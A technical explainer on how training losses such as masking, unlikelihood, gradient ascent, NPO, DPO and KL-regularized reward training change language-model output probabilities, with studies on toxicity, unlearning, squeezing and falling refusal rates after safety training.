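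The flagged tokens stay in the context $w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}$, so the model still learns to use them when predicting later text. The loss doesn't raise or lower any logit at a flagged position. At other positions, cross-entropy still lowers the flagged token's logit whenever a harmless token comes next in a similar context. If only flagged tokens ever follow a context, as may happen in the middle of a slur that spans several tokens, the loss doesn't directly train the next-token probabilities there.

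Wang and colleagues continued the pretraining of OLMo 1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, on 4 billion tokens, about 212 million of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They compared masking with ordinary training on the same documents. The masked model produced much less toxic text than the ordinarily trained one, and a simple classifier that used its hidden vectors was better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. The original OLMo model produced the least toxic text, but the classifier did worst with its vectors. A variant that replaced masking with unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of flagged tokens, gave similar results but predicted harmless Reddit text less well.

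The toxicity test used greedy decoding, so a toxic continuation with a probability of 10% could go unnoticed. The test therefore does not measure how much probability remains in the tail.

Wang and colleagues separated knowledge from expression more clearly in a second experiment, in which they fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and masked only the authors' names.

| Model | Answers that contain an author's name | Fully correct answers |
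|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Names penalised (unlikelihood) | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The model with masked names answered with "he" or "she" and kept most of the facts, because masking names leaves the facts about each person in the loss. Rathi and Radford used the same masking to prevent a model from learning medicine. They masked every medical token, which removed the facts themselves from the loss.

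### Toxic data that makes detoxification easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue for adding toxic text to pretraining. They trained models with the same 1B architecture on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus 0 to 25% posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language. They then applied several methods to reduce toxicity, including steering and direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training. Steering, the most effective method, shifts the activations of 30 attention heads along a direction associated with toxicity. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the clean model and the second is for the model with 10% toxic data. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts, with toxicity scored from 0 to 100.

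| Method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
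| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Adding toxic data made the untreated model more toxic, as the cross-entropy argument predicts, but every treatment then worked better. The comparison at equal steering strength overstates the advantage for steering, because steering raised the loss more in the model trained with toxic data. In a fairer comparison at similar loss, medium steering of that model (loss 2.85) produced less toxicity than strong steering of the clean model (2.88) on ToxiGen (8.2 versus 19.8), but slightly more on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 versus 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing, since toxicity fell a lot further at almost the same loss. Beyond 10% toxic data, toxicity after steering rose again.

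Li and colleagues attribute the effect to how a network stores concepts. A network has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions representing the concepts overlap, and shifting one also shifts others. In a tiny transformer with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, a pattern's direction overlapped less with the others as its share of the training data grew. In the billion-parameter models, simple classifiers using the attention heads' activations detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately when the model had been trained with 25% 4chan data. This fits the explanation, but such a small gain doesn't establish that reduced overlap made detoxification easier.

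### Lacking knowledge and declining to use it

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The probability of a harmful answer that works is roughly a product:

$$p(\text{attempt}) \times p(\text{correct} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

Suppose one model attempts to answer a dangerous question 1% of the time and is right in 90% of its attempts. Another, trained on filtered data, attempts it 90% of the time and is right in 1% of its attempts. Both give a correct harmful answer in 0.9% of samples. If a hostile prompt makes both models attempt an answer every time, the rate rises to 90% for the first model and 1% for the second.

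Filtering scientific text lowers the second factor. For an insult, that factor is close to 1 whatever the training data, because an insult needs no precise facts. Training can lower only the first factor, and for that the model may need examples of toxic text and of good responses to it. O'Brien and colleagues propose, as speculation, a similar distinction between knowledge and propensities. They also found that filtered models from Maini and colleagues did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. None of these experiments removed both scientific and toxic text from one corpus and ran the same tests on the resulting models.

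Maini and colleagues found that filtering made models comply with harmful requests more often, whereas Rathi and Radford report that token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. The studies filtered different topics and different units of text, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Sampling answers to a question measures the product of the two factors and cannot separate them. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), the source of the prompts above, reports the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 samples. That figure shows how often a model expresses something, and a low value could reflect either ignorance or restraint. Other measurements tell them apart:

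- The cloze test compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, so it can detect knowledge in a model that would refuse to answer.
- Fine-tuning on unrelated text can undo restraint without supplying the missing facts. After the mathematics problems, the attack success rate of normally pretrained models nearly quadrupled. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not improve the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.
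- Fine-tuning on the topic itself shows how much a model has to relearn. Quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was still there, a problem that also affects unlearning, the removal of content after training.
- Supplying the facts in the prompt tests whether the model can use them. The filtered biology models could, so what they lacked was the stored facts.

Even a model that lacks the facts gives the correct answer some probability, because the softmax rules out exact zeros and filtering classifiers miss some text. The text they miss can be enough to learn from. Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2 learned basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. A model can also guess correctly. If a harmful answer depends on one missing detail with ten equally plausible values, a model that attempts an answer gets it right 10% of the time. With six such independent details, the chance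 is one in a million. Filtering therefore protects much better against harmful answers that need many precise details than against those that need only one lucky guess.

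## Training that pushes chosen outputs down

Filtering and masking keep training from raising the probability of unwanted text. Developers can also train a model to make chosen outputs less likely, for example to stop repetition, remove private text or favour one answer over another. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, any probability a penalty removes from one output must go to others, and the usual penalties do not control which ones.

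### Four ways to penalize an output

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. Under greedy decoding, an average of 43% of the short token sequences in their transformer's text were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They kept the cross-entropy loss and added a penalty for each wrong token *c* that had already appeared in the context:

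$$\text{unlikelihood loss} = -\log(1 - p(c)).$$

The gradient on the bad token's logit is p(c), so the downward push weakens as the token becomes rarer, much like cross-entropy's push on a wrong token. The penalty also pushes up the logit of every other token i, with strength p(c)p(i)/(1 − p(c)). *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticizes this side effect because it can make irrelevant tokens more likely. It is largest when the bad token is likely. Welleck and colleagues calculate that when the penalty and the cross-entropy loss have equal weight and the bad token's probability is above 0.5, the combined loss pushes up all the other tokens, right or wrong.

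Gradient ascent simply reverses the sign of cross-entropy:

$$\text{loss} = \log p(y).$$

The push on the bad output's logit is now 1 − p(y), which approaches 1 as the output becomes rare. The loss also has no minimum, so training never reaches a point where the push stops. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient ascent for unlearning on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors. A model learns all the biographies and then has to forget some. With gradient ascent, forgetting improved only briefly, general performance quickly dropped to zero, and the model began to produce gibberish.

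Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the model with a frozen copy from before the unlearning, called the reference model. If $r(y) = \log\big(p(y \mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since then, the loss is

$$\text{NPO loss} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta r(y)}\big),$$

where β is a positive constant. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient times $2/(1+e^{-\beta r(y)})$. This weight is 1 at the start and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less likely than it was. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. Combined with cross-entropy on the data to be kept, it gave the first reasonable results for forgetting half or more of TOFU, although such scores leave open how much of the content repeated sampling could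 recover.

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss for a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ is

$$\text{DPO loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y^+) - r(y^-)]\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model. The quantity in square brackets is the margin. DPO applies ordinary cross-entropy to the chosen answer and gradient ascent to the rejected one, both with weight $\beta/(1+e^{\beta \cdot \text{margin}})$. The loss falls whenever the margin grows, which can happen even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

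The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the logit of a bad token whose probability is 0.0001. In one case the token was already that rare in the reference model, and in the other, training has reduced its probability from 0.5. The figures use β = 0.1. The DPO figures cover only the rejected token and assume that the chosen token's probability has not changed, and the DPO loss is divided by β for comparison.

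| Loss | Already rare | Brought down from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The weights in NPO and DPO depend on how far a probability has moved rather than how low it is, so a token that was rare to begin with gets the full push. With β = 1, the NPO and DPO figures in the last column drop to 0.0004 and 0.0002. Long answers also weaken the push, because small changes at each token multiply. If every token in a 100-token answer becomes half as likely, NPO's weight falls to about 0.002 even at β = 0.1.

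### The squeezing effect

A strong push on an output that is already rare mostly affects other outputs. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. It follows from the softmax gradient. A gradient-ascent step of size η against token *y* changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_i = \begin{cases} -\eta\,(1 - p(y)) & \text{if } i = y \\ +\eta\,p(i) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

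A training step that lowers a chosen token's log-probability is a cross-entropy step in reverse. The chosen token's logit falls, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of these rises most. Any of these other tokens still loses probability if its logit rises by less than the log of the softmax denominator.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and one training step with η = 1 pushes down the last token. The logits change by +0.90, +0.09, +0.0099 and −0.9999.

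| Token | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.90 | 0.953 | +6% |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.042 | −53% |
| Third | 0.0099 | 0.0043 | −57% |
| Penalized | 0.0001 | 0.000016 | −84% |

The second and third tokens were not penalized, but each loses more than half its probability. The most likely token gains 0.053, and about 99.8% of that gain comes from these two tokens, because the penalized token started with a probability of only 0.0001. Deleting the penalized token and rescaling would have raised the probability of each of the others by 0.01%.

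For small steps, a token other than the penalized one gains probability only if

$$p(i) > \sum_j p(j)^2 - p(y).$$

In this example the threshold is 0.818, so only the first token can gain probability. Jurafsky and Martin's example has a flatter distribution, with 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Penalizing "that" gives a threshold of about 0.25. One step with η = 1 lowers "that" to 0.02, raises both "all" and "the", and lowers "your" only from 0.15 to 0.13.

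The damage also depends on which token the penalty targets. In the first example, one step against the most likely token lowers its probability from 0.90 to 0.88, and all three other tokens become more likely. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which includes the work with Sutherland, describes the squeeze as stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the penalized token is less likely.

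Unlikelihood training pushes the logits in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push by p(y)/(1 − p(y)), which is about 0.0001 here. If training could change the logits freely and took very small steps, both losses would move the distribution along the same path, but unlikelihood training would move it far more slowly. A given drop in a rare token's probability would therefore take the same amount from its neighbours under either loss. The slower push gives a cross-entropy loss on good text more time to restore the neighbours, but in a short run it barely changes the bad token's probability.

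Squeezing can help if the most likely output is the one developers want. In the earlier impersonation example, if "Sorry" has a probability of 0.96 as the first token, "Sure" has 0.03 and one other token has 0.01, one step against "Sure" with η = 1 lowers the probability of "Sure" to about 0.0045 and raises that of "Sorry" to 0.99. If instead "Sure" has 0.96, "Okay" has 0.03 and "Sorry" has 0.01, the same step against "Okay", another way to agree, makes "Sure" more likely and cuts the probability of a refusal from 0.01 to about 0.004.

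### What happened in preference-trained models

Ren describes experiments on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each run trained on 5,000 preference pairs from one of two public datasets, Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, the researchers then tracked the log-probabilities of 14 kinds of response, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected answers, unrelated sentences and shuffled words.

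During ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers, rephrasings of those answers first became more likely and then less likely, while shuffled words became less likely throughout. After the switch to DPO, the chosen and rejected answers both eventually became less likely, as did nearly every other response tracked. The probability of shuffled words fell much faster than during ordinary fine-tuning at the same learning rate, although shuffled words had never appeared in training.

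To find out where the probability went, the researchers recorded the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen answer. The sequence of these top tokens became steadily more likely during DPO, also when the context was shuffled text. The sequence need not be grammatical, and it is not what the model would write under greedy decoding, because the context always comes from the fixed answer.

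The rise in the top tokens' probabilities is the best evidence for squeezing in these experiments, since a general loss of confidence would have lowered them too. It may also explain repetitive output after long DPO training. When common tokens have very high probabilities, the model can get stuck in loops, and Ren gives examples in which a model thanks the user over and over. However, the experiments do not isolate squeezing from the other effects of training on preference pairs.

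### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name "likelihood displacement" to cases where training lowers the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

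Earlier work attributed the drop in the preferred answer's probability to limited model capacity, long answers or large numbers of training examples. Razin and colleagues removed the last two factors by running DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt, chosen at random for each run, asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Before DPO, they fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

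| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "no" with a leading space, and several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no", "yes" and "yeah" |
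| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", and "maybe", "no" and "never" |

When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the preferred token became rare because its probability moved to the same word with different capitals or spacing. This was harmless, since agreeing did not become rare. In the "No" over "Never" cases, the model's behaviour partly reversed.

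#### How "yes" can gain from a lesson about "no"

The DPO gradient moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's. Any other token whose output vector points in that direction also gains probability. If the preferred and rejected tokens have similar output vectors, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and what remains may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning.

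A made-up model with three tokens shows the effect. Its output vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (2, 2) for "Never" and (1, −3) for "Yes", and its hidden vector is (3, −0.1). "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1), so one full step in that direction changes the hidden vector to (3, −1.1).

| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
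| Never | 5.8 | 3.8 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Yes | 3.3 | 6.3 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

The step succeeds by DPO's standard, since "No" goes from 1.1 to 3 times as likely as "Never". But "Yes" is now the most likely answer. In a real model, training also updates the output vectors, and that update directly favours "No". Displacement therefore happens only when the movement of the hidden vector has a larger effect than that update.

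#### Fewer refusals after training to refuse

Razin and colleagues found the same problem in safety training. They used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. For each request, the model generated two answers, and the training data marked a refusal as better than an answer that complied. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on requests held back for testing.

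Because both models already refused most requests, more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. A separate reward model had chosen the better answer in each pair. Training thus lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and some of the probability went to answers that complied. Training only on pairs of two refusals caused the problem, and so did training only on pairs of two compliant answers.

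#### Choosing pairs that differ enough

For longer answers, the effect depends on the hidden vectors at every token. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar two answers are to the model, called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H^+$ is the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer, then

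$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

A higher score means that pushing down the rejected answer interferes more with the chosen one. The full theory gives each pair of hidden vectors its own coefficient, but the score sets every coefficient to 1 because most were positive in the models and datasets the researchers checked.

The score was tested by training on sets of 512 preference pairs from five points in its range. Training on pairs with higher scores lowered the chosen answers' log-probability more, while training on pairs with low scores raised it. The number of edits separating the two answers in a pair, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict the fall.

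For the safety data, they divided the sums by answer length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back. Adding a cross-entropy loss on the chosen answers also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. Filtering is effective but discards most of the data, at least when a model produces so many pairs of two refusals.

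### Whether squeezing explains displacement

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon. The two are worth distinguishing because squeezing is one possible cause of displacement.

Razin and colleagues, according to Ren, object that an analysis of a single squeezing step cannot capture what happens during DPO. Their experiments with single-token answers show why. When both answers follow the same context, the upward and downward updates largely cancel. If training could change the logits freely, the preferred token's logit would rise, the rejected token's would fall by the same amount, and the others would not change, so the preferred token would always gain probability.

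Squeezing also predicts that the most likely token gains probability. In OLMo-1B, "No" was usually the most likely token, with an average starting probability of 0.85, but its probability fell to nearly zero. The basic squeezing calculation cannot explain this drop because it holds the hidden vector fixed, and the vector's movement can account for the drop.

Ren agrees that the updates cancel in this case, but replies that longer answers share a context only at the first token. If one answer begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the model predicts their later tokens from different contexts, so the updates no longer cancel. A small experiment supports this. Ren trained a model with a 16-token vocabulary and fixed hidden vectors to raise the probability of random sequences, which made its distributions flatter. When the training also penalized other random sequences of the same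 length, the distributions became more peaked.

The reply shows that squeezing can still occur in paired training, but the random sequences in that experiment are much less alike than real preference pairs. Squeezing probably explains the loss of probability across unrelated text well, but when the two answers are nearly the same, similar hidden and output vectors are probably a better explanation for why the preferred answer becomes less likely.

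### The same problem in group-based reinforcement learning

DPO usually trains on a fixed collection of answers, many of which the model would seldom produce. Ren and Sutherland argue that training on the model's own answers helps because the rejected ones then start out more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, trains on the model's own answers, but this only partly solves the problem. GRPO samples several answers to a question, raises the probability of those that score above the group's average, and penalizes every token of the others.

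In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each mathematics question from models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They kept the questions that got both right and wrong answers and made one GRPO update on each, starting from the original model each time. They found that the update barely raised the probability of the correct answers to some questions and lowered it for others, which they call lazy likelihood displacement.

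Removing the penalties and keeping only the upward pushes usually made the correct answers gain much more probability, often several times as much. This is good evidence that the penalties caused most of the shortfall, because everything else stayed the same. The most affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right, or that reached the right result in the wrong format. Penalizing every token in such an answer also penalizes the reasoning it shares with correct answers.

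Removing the penalties altogether is not a good fix, however, because it lowered one 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score by 1.3% in full training. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) offers a possible reason. It separated the two halves of DPO and found that raising the probability of preferred outputs accounted for most of the effect on data like the training data, but lowering the probability of rejected outputs helped shape the model's behaviour on other data later in training.

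Deng and colleagues instead weaken the penalty on selected tokens in wrong answers. They use the correct answers in the group to find the tokens whose penalties most reduce the probability of those correct answers. They report consistent improvements on mathematics tests for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

### Stopping the push when an answer is already unlikely

The squeezing calculation suggests two other fixes. One is to make rejected answers more likely before DPO starts, and the other is to weaken the downward push on them once they become rare. Ren tried the first by including both the chosen and the rejected answers in the ordinary fine-tuning before DPO. ChatGPT and Claude 3 compared this model's answers with those of a model trained the usual way. Before DPO, the new model won about 47% of the comparisons with either judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT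 as the judge and 60% with Claude. After two more passes, these figures fell to 67% and 54%, and both models still produced some repetitive text.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found that in models that process images and text, squeezing comes from "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already finds unlikely. DPO's own weight often does not shrink enough to suppress their effect. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, a preprint, therefore add a gate that depends on the rejected answer's current probability:

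$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y^+) - g\,r(y^-)]\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(\alpha(s - \tau)\big).$$

Here *s* is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities, and training treats the gate *g* as a constant at each step. With the paper's settings, α = 50 and τ = 0.1, *g* is 0.99 when *s* is 0.2, 0.5 when *s* is 0.1, and about 0.02 when *s* is 0.02. Another version of the gate uses only the answer's least likely tokens. With its default settings, it never reduces the rejected term by more than 56%.

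The table compares gating with several alternatives on Pythia-410M, using the Anthropic-HH dataset. IPO and Cal-DPO are other preference losses, and Cal-DPO also pulls each answer's change in log-probability towards a fixed target. DPO-Shift reduces the weight of all rejected answers. Changes in log-probability are in nats, relative to the model before preference training.

| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
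|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on both answers | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Ordinary DPO made a typical chosen answer about 150,000 times less likely, while gated DPO made it about three times more likely and left unrelated answers almost as likely as before. Fine-tuning on both the chosen and rejected answers before DPO did not reduce the drop in the chosen answers' probability, although it did reduce the damage to unrelated text. This result qualifies the case for Ren's repair, but the two studies measured different things, since a model can write better answers even when the exact answers in its training data become less likely.

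The result supports the idea that pushing down very unlikely answers causes much of the drop in the chosen answers' probability, though Cal-DPO achieved almost the same result without a gate. The gate's effect depends on τ. When Mouiche and Bahi combined the gate with fine-tuning on both answers and set τ to 0.03, it barely activated on Pythia-410M, and the log-probability of the chosen answers still fell by 5.42 nats. Their largest models had about 7 billion parameters, and they measured likelihoods and compared answers but did not measure refusal rates.

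Gating also suppresses the rejected answers less. DPO lowered them by 26.35 nats and gated DPO by only 7.31, calculated by subtracting the margin from the change in the chosen answers. A typical rejected answer became about 1,500 times less likely with the gate and about 280 billion times less likely without it. This difference hardly matters when the rejected answer is an awkward sentence, and even the larger reduction guarantees little against a harmful answer because it applies to only one wording.

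## What reward-based training does to unlikely outputs

Training on a preference pair lowers the probability of one wording of a bad answer. Reward-based training instead scores the answers the model writes during training, so nobody has to list the bad ones in advance. The score may come from a program that checks a mathematical result, or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Either way, training can score an answer only after the model has produced it.

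### How reward moves a logit

The mathematics is simplest if each complete answer to a prompt counts as a single choice with its own logit. The model's average reward is then

$$\bar r = \sum_j p(j)\, r(j).$$

Its derivative with respect to one answer's logit is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i} = p(i)\,\big(r(i) - \bar r\big).$$

A policy gradient step raises the logit of each answer with above-average reward and lowers the rest, changing each logit in proportion to the answer's current probability.

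When a model greatly underrates a good answer, cross-entropy keeps pushing the answer's logit up by an amount close to the answer's frequency in the data. The policy gradient barely changes the logit of a rare answer, however good or bad the answer is. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million and a reward of 0, while the average reward is 0.5. With a learning rate of η = 1, one step lowers its logit by 0.0000005. If nothing else changed, halving its probability would take about two million steps.

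In practice, developers estimate this gradient from samples. A sampled answer gets a push of almost η times its reward gap, and an unsampled one gets almost none, so a rare answer's tiny average push comes from occasional large ones. A run that draws 100,000 answers to the prompt has about a 9.5% chance of including the one-in-a-million answer. If that answer appears and is penalized, the push can cause the squeezing effect described earlier.

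An unsampled answer can still lose probability when other logits rise. For small steps, the change in its log-probability is

$$\Delta \log p(i) \approx \eta\Big[p(i)\big(r(i)-\bar r\big) - \sum_j p(j)^2\big(r(j)-\bar r\big)\Big].$$

The second term is the same for every answer, and the first is negligible for very rare answers. The probabilities of very rare answers therefore all rise or fall by the same factor, whatever their reward.

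### The optimum with a KL penalty

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reward training. The objective is

$$\bar r - \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the sum is the reverse KL divergence from the reference. The distribution that maximizes this objective is

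$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a model's penalized reward falls short of the maximum by exactly β times the reverse KL divergence from the model to p\*. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as minimizing that divergence.

With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, the odds of the worse answer against the better one fall by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Suppose harmful answers to a prompt have a total probability of 1% under the reference model and a reward of 0, and all other answers have a reward of 1. At the optimum, the total probability of harmful answers falls to about one in 2.2 million. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference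 model does, so with a softmax reference model, no answer's probability reaches zero.

The formula also shows that if a reward model mistakenly scores a harmful answer as highly as a good one, training does not change their relative odds for any β.

### Why training may not reach the optimum

The optimum assumes that training has compared all answers, including those the model has never sampled, and that the penalty works exactly as in the formula. Computing the exact penalty would require a sum over all possible answers, so developers estimate it from sampled ones. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two common estimates. K1 is the log of the ratio of the model's probability for a sampled token to the reference model's. K3 uses the inverse ratio ρ and equals ρ − 1 − log ρ. Both estimate the divergence correctly on average, but their gradients depend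 on where the developer adds them. The table shows the results of training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics with freshly sampled answers.

| Estimate | Added to | Gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | reward | correct on average | stable |
| K1 | loss | zero on average | unstable |
| K3 | reward | biased | collapsed |
| K3 | loss | biased | stable |

Using K1 in the loss is therefore equivalent, on average, to having no penalty. GRPO, the group-based method introduced earlier, uses K3 in the loss, which trains stably but does not optimize the intended objective. Some developers set β to zero, which removes the penalty.

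The model may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a weak penalty then favours narrow models. Suppose the reference is right half the time, and training can reach only two models. The narrow model is right 99.9% of the time, always with the same answer, which had a probability of 1% in the reference. The varied model is right 99% of the time and gives all the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference. Their reverse KL divergences from the reference are about 4.6 and 0.6. The varied model scores higher at β = 0.01 (0.984 against 0.953), but the narrow one scores higher at β = 0.001 (0.994 against 0.989).

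### Does reverse KL cause mode collapse?

In mode collapse, a model concentrates probability on one or a few answers when many would be good. A common explanation is reverse KL, which, unlike forward KL, weights errors by the model's own probabilities, so leaving out part of what the target includes adds little to the loss. This is why textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

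GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, dispute that this explains collapse in reward training. If a single bell curve has to fit a target with two peaks, reverse KL does choose one peak and forward KL does spread over both. A model flexible enough to match the target exactly can get there with either, because both divergences are zero only when the two distributions are equal. The more important matter is then whether the target itself is diverse. For any two answers, the optimum above gives

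$$\log\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If two answers are equally likely in the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common setting, the higher-reward answer becomes $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other. Training with a reward model that slightly prefers one good poem to another therefore pushes the model towards always writing the same poem. If the rewards are equal, as they are for correct answers in mathematics, the ratio stays as it was in the reference, so a correct solution that was a thousand times rarer than another remains a thousand times rarer, however low β is.

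When one answer has a higher reward and another is likelier in the reference model, β determines which is more likely after training. In one simulation, the likelier answer had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the rarer one had 1.0 and −5.95. The formula predicts that the rarer answer overtakes the other when β falls below about 0.13, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

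Replacing the penalty with forward KL changes the optimum to

$$p^*(y) = \frac{\beta\, p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where Λ is the constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Equally rewarded answers still keep their old ratio, so this does not rescue rare correct answers either. It is also much gentler on bad ones. In the earlier example with β = 0.1 and harmful answers at 1%, the forward-KL optimum leaves them at about 0.09%, roughly 2,000 times as much as the reverse-KL optimum.

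GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model was already more likely to output. Their theory of the optimum does not fully explain this collapse. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so a complete collapse goes further than the theory predicts unless that ratio was already extreme.

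The policy gradient can also widen the gap between equally good answers. Suppose "1" and "2" are both correct and earn a reward of 1, while wrong answers earn 0. If "1" has a probability of 0.6 and "2" has 0.3, the average reward is 0.9. The expected update to each answer's logit is proportional to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which gives 0.06 for "1" and 0.03 for "2", so "1" becomes even more likely relative to "2". *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes this pressure to the average-reward objective and describes the KL penalty as only opposing it.

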